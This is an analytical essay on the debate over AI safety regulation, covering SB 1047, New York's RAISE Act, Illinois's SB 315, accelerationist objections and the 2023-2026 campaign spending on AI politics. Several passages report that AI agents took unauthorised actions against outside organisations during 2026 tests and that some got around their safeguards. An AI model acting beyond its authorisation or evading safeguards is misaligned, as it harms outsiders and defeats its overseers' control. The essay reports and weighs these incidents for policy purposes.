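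Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, three for discovery and nine for everything else. A perfect narrow tool for discovery would save three years. A general agent that also cut the other nine years by a third, by handling designs, paperwork and recruitment, would save six. Neither could do much about the last six years, when doctors are waiting to see how the drug affects patients. Barnett is probably right that general agents would do more for medicine than narrow tools, but his own point about factories and equipment implies a limit on how much more.

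He is less convincing when he says that danger and usefulness can't be separated. An agent that books flights needs a payment card, but the card can have a spending limit, and the agent doesn't need permission to copy itself to another computer. An agent that reads medical papers may not need to send anything over the internet. Safeguards like these remove some danger and very little usefulness. They work less well for an agent whose job is to run a research laboratory, because freedom to act is most of what its owner is paying for. They may also fail if the agent can get around them, as some agents did during tests in 2026.

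Developers can also time releases so that defenses improve first. They could give a new agent to the maintainers of important software some months before releasing it to everyone, or hold back an agent that is very good at biology until hospitals have better protection. That would delay some benefits, but by much less than the ten-year pause that Barnett strongly objects to.

Donors have more influence here than over AI in general. The grants in the AI safety funder bulletin came to about $550 million for 2025, so another $100 million would have increased them by 18 per cent. The same sum is about 0.014 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. A larger share doesn't guarantee better results, since some safety research may achieve nothing. But protective technologies often lack paying customers, because someone who installs an air filter in a school can't charge the neighbours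 who avoid flu as a result.

Funders also don't need to guess which method will work. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries, to be paid only if manufacturers delivered them. Funders could similarly promise to reward anyone who makes a cheap lamp that cleans the air safely, or who proves that a widely used program is free of certain flaws.

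Funders would find it harder to delay the release of a dangerous agent. A head start for defenders lasts only until another company releases an equally capable agent to everyone, so the laboratories would have to agree to wait or governments would have to make them.

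## The arguments against AI safety regulation

Few accelerationists want governments to delay AI development. Accelerationists argue that the harms of AI are speculative and that regulation protects large companies while hurting start-ups and open-source developers. They also argue that regulation concentrates power in government, that differing laws across U.S. states fragment the market, and that slowing down would let China take the lead. Each objection is stronger against some laws than others, so it helps to know what legislators have written.

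### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. The bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

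New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 are milder. Both take effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follow a law California passed in 2025, after the veto. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the states share two thresholds: 10²⁶ operations for a "frontier model" and $500 million of annual revenue for a large developer.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
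|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Anyone who trains such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, incident reports, no release at unreasonable risk | Published safety framework, disclosures, incident reports | Published safety framework, disclosures, incident reports, registration |
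| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Attorney general and emergency management agency |

Only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A developer based elsewhere is still covered if people in one of these states can use its model.

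Neither side seems to have a convincing estimate of the cost. Suppose a company hires ten extra people at $400,000 each and pays an auditor $1 million. The total of $5 million a year is 1 per cent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.05 per cent for one with revenue of $10 billion. The penalties are also small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation in New York, and Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* gives a figure of $3 million for Illinois. If compliance costs were close to this hypothetical but plausible total, a cynical company might find a single fine cheaper than complying, although repeated violations would change the calculation and the company would also face bad publicity.

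### Rules on building AI and rules on using it

Perault (2025), head of AI policy at Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments should punish people who do harm with AI and leave model development alone. If somebody attacks a neighbour with a hammer, the police arrest the attacker, and nobody writes a law about how to make hammers. Congress likewise didn't regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* calls rules on development a bank shot because they try to prevent fraud indirectly, by making the toolmaker fill in an assessment, when prosecutors could go after the fraudster.

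The argument for punishing misuse of AI instead of regulating its development is persuasive for fraud. But governments regulate how companies make cars, medicines and aeroplanes because punishment after the event sometimes comes too late. Someone planning to die in an attack won't worry much about prison, and a company worth $1 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can't pay for most of it.

The firm itself holds a less strict version of Perault's view. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office could test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons and the ability to evade human control. It would also require developers of powerful models to publish a few facts, such as who built the model, when they released it and which languages it supports. Those facts might help a customer choose a model, but they would be of little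 use to anyone worried about a catastrophe.

The distinction between development and use matters because the six objections don't apply equally to both.

| Objection | Rules on development | Rules on use |
|---|---|---|
| The harms are speculative | Applies, since the rules come before any harm | Mostly doesn't apply, since courts can wait for a victim |
| Rules protect incumbents | Strong against licences, weaker against reporting duties | Applies when small firms need lawyers too |
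| Rules hurt start-ups and open source | Strongest for open models, whose makers can't control copies | Falls on whoever uses the model |
| Rules empower the state | Strong against licences and registers of chips | Stronger if officials have to watch the public |
| State laws fragment the market | One state can bind developers everywhere | Fifty states can each have their own rules |
| China will win | Applies if the rules delay training or release | Applies if they slow adoption |

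### Speculative harms

Andreessen (2023) makes the fullest version of this objection in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay he published four months before his manifesto. He thinks the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone is a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive. He also complains that those who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. He accepts that criminals and hostile governments will use AI to do harm, but sees no need for new laws because hacking, theft and bioterrorism are already crimes.

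Whether AI is alive has little to do with whether it is dangerous. A chess program isn't alive, and perhaps it doesn't want anything as a person does, but it will still capture its opponent's queen. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when writing about tutoring children but treats it as mere code when writing about danger.

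By January 2026 a16z was making a more careful argument. *How Should AI Be Regulated?* argues that policymakers should leave model development alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could do without it. This is a sensible standard, and SB 1047 had included part of it by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

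Supporters of the bill denied that the dangers were remote. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, told the broadcaster KQED that people were already trying to do the things it covered, such as shutting down the electric grid, and that the question was whether to let AI make this easier. Governor Newsom (2024), who vetoed the bill, partly agreed. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

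In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real organisations, mostly during tests. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, so Andreessen's claim that people control AI as they control any other machine was false in these cases, whether or not the agents had goals in any deep sense.

Andreessen had asked what would count as evidence that AI is dangerous, and incidents in which software attacked strangers without being told to are at least the kind of evidence he was asking for. An agent that pursues a task too aggressively is not plotting against humanity, though, and the incidents don't show that AI will cause a disaster, let alone human extinction.

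AI agents are also a problem for the claim that existing laws are enough. Criminal law usually requires a person who acted with intent or recklessness, and when an agent does something its owner neither wanted nor foresaw, there may be no such person. SB 1047 addressed this by including in its definition of critical harm mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human supervision and did what would be a crime if a human did it.

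The newer laws might not require companies to report every incident of this kind. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident in New York only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. That clause would not cover an agent that broke into a company and hurt nobody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but it would probably not cover most cases. SB 1047 would have required companies to report more, including any model that did things no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

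The best-known opponents of a slowdown didn't change their minds. In September Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In its roadmap, a16z had already given the more substantial answer, which is to test for such behaviour and use AI for defence.

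Someone who shares Barnett's faith in trial and error could go further and argue that the method worked in 2026, since the faults appeared while they were still survivable and engineers began fixing them. That is a good point, but it depends on companies disclosing what went wrong. They did so in these cases, and a reporting law would make sure they continued when it was less convenient.

Better evidence would be the rate of unauthorised actions per million hours of agents' work, tracked as models improve and companies add safeguards. If that rate fell towards zero even for the most capable agents, the case for strict rules would be much weaker. For deliberate misuse, the useful evidence is a trial comparing people who have AI with similar people who have only a search engine.

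### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen compares supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers in economists' account of Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was ruining society, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because it made them rich. He thinks AI's Baptists sincerely believe in regulation, while its bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. In his view, the bootleggers get the law they want, and the Baptists don't get the results they hoped for. His example is the Dodd–Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to rein in banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks then grew much larger.

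The argument that regulation favors large companies assumes that they can bear its costs more easily than small ones, that they can influence how officials write the rules, and that the rules would keep out rivals who would otherwise have succeeded. These assumptions are plausible for licensing. Erwin, who works on innovation policy at Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, says in *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* that a licensing scheme from Senator Richard Blumenthal would have handed "the Sam Altmans of the world" a cartel. He is right to worry, because established companies have an incentive to make permission hard to get if newcomers need it to compete.

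But neither New York nor Illinois requires a licence, and their heaviest duties begin at $500 million of revenue. A start-up with revenue of $20 million gains a small advantage from SB 315, because its biggest rivals have to pay for audits and it doesn't. The companies haven't behaved much like bootleggers either. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill. Gadget Review reports that it backed SB 315, which an industry trade group opposed. Perhaps OpenAI would rather have a rule it can easily meet now than a harsher one later. That motive would be self-interested, but it wouldn't show that the law keeps competitors out of the market.

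Andreessen also counts many safety researchers as bootleggers, because universities and charities pay them to warn about AI's risks. By that standard, an investor with a portfolio of AI companies is one too. He rightly says that impugning people's motives isn't enough to answer their arguments.

Counting the new companies that train frontier models before and after the rules take effect would help to settle this, but the example of banking suggests the count would be hard to interpret. Very few new American banks opened in the years after Dodd–Frank, as the theory predicts. But interest rates were also unusually low, which makes it harder for a small bank to profit from deposits and loans, so regulation can't be the only cause.

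### Start-ups and open models

Perault points out that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a new law and a start-up can't. This is true of most laws, and it's why legislators set thresholds. A threshold of $100 million in computing spending on one model, for example, would exempt a three-person start-up.

Thresholds go out of date, however. On a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the firm, calls them "a time bomb". If the price of computing fell by 30 per cent a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $24 million in four years, and a rule that counted only computing operations would apply to much smaller companies. New York's $100 million cost test guards against this, although inflation would gradually lower that threshold in real terms. Perault would prefer thresholds based on a company's presence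 in the market instead of its spending on training, as the $500 million revenue test roughly is.

Newsom, by contrast, objected that SB 1047 regulated models by size. He thought a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, and that the law would give people false confidence. He also disliked applying strict standards to even the most basic functions just because a large system performed them. California Compute's *SB 1047 Veto* replies that no bill can anticipate every danger, and that legislators could have passed this one and widened it later. A law that covered every dangerous small model would also cover many start-ups, so moving the threshold can't meet both Newsom's objection and Perault's.

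Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, alter and run the model. Andreessen wants no barriers to open models, because they let students learn and give customers an alternative to the big companies.

SB 1047 didn't forbid open releases, and its shutdown rule covered only copies that the developer controlled. But the developer also had to take reasonable care that other people's copies didn't pose an unreasonable risk, and had to consider what would happen if someone removed the safeguards. The bill applied the same duty to open and closed developers, but it would have been much harder for open developers to meet. A company that sells access to its model can suspend a customer who is trying to make a weapon, but a company that has published the weights can't stop that person from using them.

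That may be justified, since nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. But it could also have deprived the public of some very useful software to prevent harms that never occurred. The RAISE Act and SB 315 mostly require documents and reports, which developers of open models can produce as easily as developers of closed ones.

The a16z podcast says that uncertainty about the law is already discouraging open releases. Companies could support this claim by naming the models they held back and the rule that deterred them. It would be just as important to know how much more damage people do with open models than with closed ones of similar ability.

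### Power in the hands of the state

Accelerationists argue that officials can't restrict AI without extensive surveillance, that powers created for an emergency outlast it, and that a government with a monopoly on powerful AI would be very hard to remove. Their argument from variance leads to the same concern, which was also behind Bayeslord's fear of a global panopticon. In the diyhpl.us transcript, Jezos says that slowing technology and seeking control are "the same goal". Andreessen thinks AI has spread so widely that stopping it would take a world government watching every computer.

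The federal licensing bill that Reason described gives opponents of AI safety regulation some support. Developers would have needed permits before building software, from an agency that could have attached any conditions it liked. Buying, selling or transporting a single high-performance chip without the right form would have been a crime. In an emergency, officials could have seized and destroyed equipment. The agency would also have been funded partly by the fines it imposed, giving it little incentive for restraint. Even people who trust today's officials with these powers may not trust whoever holds them after the next election.

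Reason argued that an early draft of SB 1047 could have a similarly authoritarian effect. The magazine objected to a new Frontier Model Division and to a requirement that developers prove in advance that their models could never cause critical harm. Legislators later replaced the division with a board inside an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and the final text required "reasonable care". Zvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* summarises most of the required safeguards as having a policy, telling the state what it is, and following it.

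One part of the final bill resembles what bayeslord feared. Companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model. This is a form of surveillance, though banks already ask their customers more intrusive questions and few people rent computing power on that scale.

Regulating how people use AI could require far more surveillance than regulating its development, which is awkward for libertarians. A regulator of frontier development has a handful of companies to inspect, while an official who wants to stop people using AI for fraud or propaganda may want to read what millions of users type. Someone who mainly fears mass surveillance should probably prefer inspecting the companies. Having no regulation would also leave power concentrated, because a few unelected chief executives would make the decisions about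 the most capable systems.

New York's legislature gave the Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Opponents' fear of regulatory overreach will look exaggerated if the department stays close to the text of the law, but would look much better founded if it kept widening the rules or investigated companies for their politics.

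### Fifty sets of rules

Developers can't easily train a separate model for each state, so a company that wants customers in Illinois will probably follow Illinois's requirements everywhere. a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* therefore warns that a single large state could end up setting the rules for the nation. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* predicts that differing state requirements would burden large platforms but "cripple Little Tech", the firm's name for start-ups. President Trump took the same position in a December 2025 executive order, which told federal agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

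*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a16z, adds a constitutional argument against state AI laws. It relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far a state may interfere with trade between states even when Congress has passed no law. The argument is serious but not certain to succeed, since in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs.

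So far the states have mostly copied each other. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that New York's original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature then rewrote it to match California's law. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, this would leave two of the largest states with much the same framework. Illinois's audit requirement is a real difference, but a company can hire an auditor for Illinois without breaking any rule in New York. Such differences are a nuisance, but Congress would have a much better reason to step in if state laws contradicted each other.

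The firm's own proposal might make the fragmentation worse. It wants Congress to regulate development and the states to regulate harmful use. The states would then write separate rules on hiring software, chatbots that discuss mental health, and AI in insurance and schools, and there is no reason to expect all of them to include a $500 million exemption. Those rules would affect a start-up that builds on another company's model much more than an audit of OpenAI would.

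Many state politicians don't want to give up their powers. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reports that nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter, written by a South Carolina Republican, against efforts to curtail state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said he would go ahead with his own rules. These politicians can fairly say that the states acted because Congress hadn't.

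Testing the fragmentation argument would mean listing each duty, marking the ones a company can't meet at the same time, and adding up what each further state costs once the company has complied with the first. A single national law would be tidier, but whether it would be better depends on what Congress put in it, since a minimally burdensome standard could require nothing.

### The race with China

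Andreessen thinks the greatest danger of AI is that China will dominate it and spread its system of surveillance around the world. He proposes a strategy he credits to Ronald Reagan, "We win, they lose." Erwin agrees, and adds that Huawei and other Chinese companies will benefit if regulation restricts American firms. The argument holds only if rules slow American companies noticeably, China doesn't slow down too, and the lead matters more than whatever the rules would prevent.

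The strength of the China argument depends heavily on the rule. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. A two-week delay for paperwork would use up about a thirteenth of that lead, or less if the company did the paperwork while testing the model. A six-month pause would use up all of it. The argument is therefore a strong objection to a pause by one country but a weak one to a yearly audit. China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required security assessments from companies that offer chatbots to the public, mostly out of concern about what the chatbots might output.

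Some safety rules would protect an American lead in AI. SB 1047 would have required developers to defend their models against "advanced persistent threats", which in practice largely means foreign intelligence services. A spy who copied a model that took billions of dollars to develop would erode the developer's lead more than any auditor could. Publishing a model's weights also gives it to China, so Andreessen's wish for global American dominance conflicts with his wish for no barriers to open source. He might argue, perhaps rightly, that the world is better off using open American models than open Chinese ones, but that is a different goal from keeping a technological lead.

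Erwin's claim that effective altruists think China should win is unfair, because many of them support export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to hold China back. Some people who fear AI accept the argument for racing and want the more careful companies to win. Others reply that a lead helps little if nobody knows how to control what the winner builds.

Researchers can measure how many months separate the best American and Chinese models. If that gap closed faster after a rule took effect than before, Erwin would have a case. It is harder to know whether China would accept limits if it could check that the Americans were also observing them, and nobody can find out without asking China.

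### Standards like those for medicines and aircraft

Some people who fear AI think that laws like SB 315 are much too weak. They want AI companies to satisfy independent experts that a very powerful system is under control before releasing it, so that the burden of proof would fall on the company, not the public. Drug companies already have to show regulators that a medicine is safe and works before selling it, and aircraft makers need a certificate before an airline can carry passengers in their planes. Those who favor this approach expect companies to respond by building useful tools that they can control, and to leave superintelligence until somebody knows how to make it safe.

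An Illinois audit is very different from this. The auditor checks whether a company complies with the law and with the safety framework it wrote, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could do well in the audit.

In the conversation with the e/acc founders, Andreessen argues that societies have come to presume that anything new is harmful, so people who block progress get the moral credit. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, similarly complains in a16z's *AI Doesn’t Need New Rules Yet* that governments are rushing to regulate something they don't yet understand. Slow approval would have invisible victims, as it does with drugs. With AI, it would also keep the public on outdated models. If a company makes a better model every six months and approval takes a year, the public will always be using a model two generations old, which may also be less safe because the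 new one has fixed its faults.

Regulators would also find it hard to define what a company had to prove. A drug trial tests one medicine for one disease, and doctors can count how many patients recover. A general-purpose model does thousands of things, and there is no agreed test for whether it would behave well in situations the testers didn't anticipate. Without such a test, a regulator might reject every model or approve any application with enough paperwork, and either outcome would favor the company with the most lawyers.

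These are good reasons not to copy the drug system in detail, but they don't refute the comparison. Aircraft regulators also oversee complicated machines, and they don't rely only on advance approval. Airlines report near misses, independent investigators publish the causes of each crash, and other companies learn from these reports. Regulators let Boeing do much of the certification of its 737 MAX itself, which led to two crashes that killed 346 people and is a reason to want inspectors who don't depend on the company.

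Many of the unauthorised actions of 2026 happened while the companies were still testing their agents, which complicates the argument for both sides. Rules about what a company may release, or what customers may do with the product, would have applied too late to prevent those actions. Drug regulation covers the testing stage, because a company needs permission before it tries a new medicine on people. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a standard for how companies contain their agents during tests. It would delay release very little, and companies would owe it to the outsiders their agents might reach online.

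## The campaign against AI regulation and its results, 2023 to 2026

Andreessen's firm, a16z, began turning these arguments into a political programme in December 2023. His partner Ben Horowitz announced that it would back any candidate, of either party, who favoured an optimistic future built on technology, and oppose anyone who wanted to choke it off. Over the next three years the firm and its allies helped stop one state law, gained a president's support and spent tens of millions of dollars on elections. They didn't get what they wanted most, pre-emption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject.

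### From Newsom's veto to the Senate vote

The campaign's first big fight was over California's SB 1047, in 2024. Andreessen's firm lobbied against the bill, and Y Combinator, whose president Garry Tan had put "e/acc" in his profile, organised a letter from start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Musk supported it, and Anthropic decided after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Accelerationists can claim part of the credit, but Newsom had other reasons to listen to Pelosi and the state's largest companies. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, introduced a milder one the next year, which Newsom signed.

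Republicans in Congress then tried to block AI laws in every state at once. The House put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into its 2025 budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz promoted it in the Senate. The Senate's version would have required states to comply with it to receive new federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

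That margin exaggerates how many senators objected to pre-emption in principle. A compromise had collapsed the day before, and even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was certain to fail. By November, Republicans were proposing similar language again, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That attempt also failed.

### Overriding the states without Congress

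President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, and told David Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a law for Congress. An executive order instructs federal agencies but can't repeal state laws. A later president could also withdraw it, as Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* points out.

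On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, asking Congress for the "minimally burdensome national standard" described in the order. The framework had no legal force either. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law "impliedly" overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's, meaning that it can displace them even if Congress never said so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these federal measures was a statute.

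The administration got further by putting pressure on individual states. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but after the letter it died in the Senate. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the June primary, by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

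Colorado made larger concessions. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but Polis had been uneasy about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it once.

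### How Leading the Future works

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, a16z and other investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The group's model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which put $133 million into congressional races in 2024. Fairshake spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. She lost her primary, and other politicians noticed. One of Leading the Future's strategists, Josh Vlasto, also works for Fairshake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC*.

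The main committee has two affiliates, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026). The network's election advertisements often don't mention AI. American Mission praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. Think Big attacked Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts. Bores answered that he had left Palantir because of its immigration enforcement work, and pointed out that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a donor to Leading the Future.

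Leading the Future's largest donors are Andreessen, Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. The Brockmans gave $25 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) says Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025 and $25 million by the end of the campaign. Ron Conway, an investor who usually supports Democrats, and the AI search company Perplexity gave smaller amounts. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, says the network routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

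Leading the Future asks for a "national regulatory framework" for AI. Reporters at the news site NOTUS called the phrase a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. A national framework could be strict, but the group wants a light one, which it says is necessary for jobs and for beating China.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First a few months later. Carson said that his opponents' attempt to "replay the crypto battle" had forced his side to respond. He and Stewart chose much the same structure as their opponents, with a nonprofit called Public First Action, a super PAC for each party and a third for both. They support transparency rules for companies that train the most powerful models and export controls on advanced chips, and they oppose any federal law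 that would override state AI laws.

Anthropic is the largest known donor to Public First Action. It pledged $20 million in February 2026 and gave a second $20 million in July. According to Scripps News, Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million the group had raised by September, probably through these two gifts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million himself.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. This restriction has a limited effect because a nonprofit can still pay for an advertisement that praises a politician's position on AI without asking anyone to vote, and a restricted gift frees other donors' money for campaigning.

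Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. By late October it was preparing what HR NEWS expected to be the largest stock-market debut in history. It already publishes a safety framework, so a law requiring one would require little change from it, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. None of this shows that the company is insincere, and it had supported tougher rules before Public First existed. But the contest was partly between two groups of AI investors and executives, and neither can claim to have simply represented the public against the industry.

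### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future set out to make an example of Bores, as the crypto super PAC Fairshake had done with Katie Porter. It spent a little over $8 million against him in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. On 23 June he lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. With 85 per cent of the votes counted, Lasher had 39.1 per cent and Bores 35.

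It is unclear whether the $8 million spent against Bores caused his defeat. His supporters in the AI world spent a good deal more. Estimates of Public First's share range from about $13 million in federal filings to $15 million in later reports, and Fortune (2026) counts $19 million from all the committees that favoured AI safety. Lasher also had the endorsements of the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC financed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. The race was decided by about four points, so any of these factors could have affected the result.

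The industry did not get a friendlier congressman either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Bores thinks the attacks mostly made AI a bigger issue. A defeated candidate could be expected to say so, but many observers agreed that the attacks let him run as the industry's enemy. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, pointed out that Public First had also failed, because it had wanted to show that it could elect a champion of AI regulation.

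The two opposing networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42 percent, on the Bores race.

### The industry divides

OpenAI's employees objected strongly after the Bores race, and Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* dates this to September. In mid-October Conway distanced himself from the group and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't donate again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

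After a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, several laboratory leaders began asking for measures that accelerationists had opposed for three years. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate on it. Anthropic promised to adopt the evaluator proposal unilaterally. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right."

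This made it harder for accelerationists to dismiss caution as a concern of outsiders who don't understand the technology, but its significance is limited. A chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so first, and a national rule could suit a company that wants to be free of fifty state ones.

Trump refused to slow AI down, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). Instead, on 29 September, he signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Some of these commitments resemble what Illinois will require by law, but the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it left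 state laws unchanged.

### The November results

By the autumn both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election and Leading the Future $7.4 million, though Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank.

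Its biggest bet was Darline Graham, the Republican senator for South Carolina, whom Trump had chosen for the race. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. In the final weeks her seat looked less and less secure, and American Mission and a closely linked super PAC called Building the Future spent $4.8 million to save it. Graham took 46.5 per cent and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". (Some reports give just over $2 million, which is American Mission's spending alone.)

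American Mission also spent over $500,000 each on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who both lost. Public First did better with some of the candidates accelerationists most wanted to keep out of Congress. Scott Wiener won a House seat in California after Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, also won a House seat.

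According to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported won, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 of them won. These win rates, 85 per cent and 59 per cent, look like a comfortable victory for Leading the Future.

But these rates mostly reflect which races each group entered. A group that supported 40 candidates who each had a 98 per cent chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance should expect about 43 winners out of 48, even if its money had no effect. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found this pattern at Fairshake, which boasted of a success rate of about 92 per cent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

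White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reports that candidates backed by the two industries had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. That figure combines the two industries, and crypto spent about twice as much as AI, so it doesn't show how Leading the Future did alone. Even the label "safe" can mislead, as with Flint's district, which Fox News described as reliably Republican before his primary.

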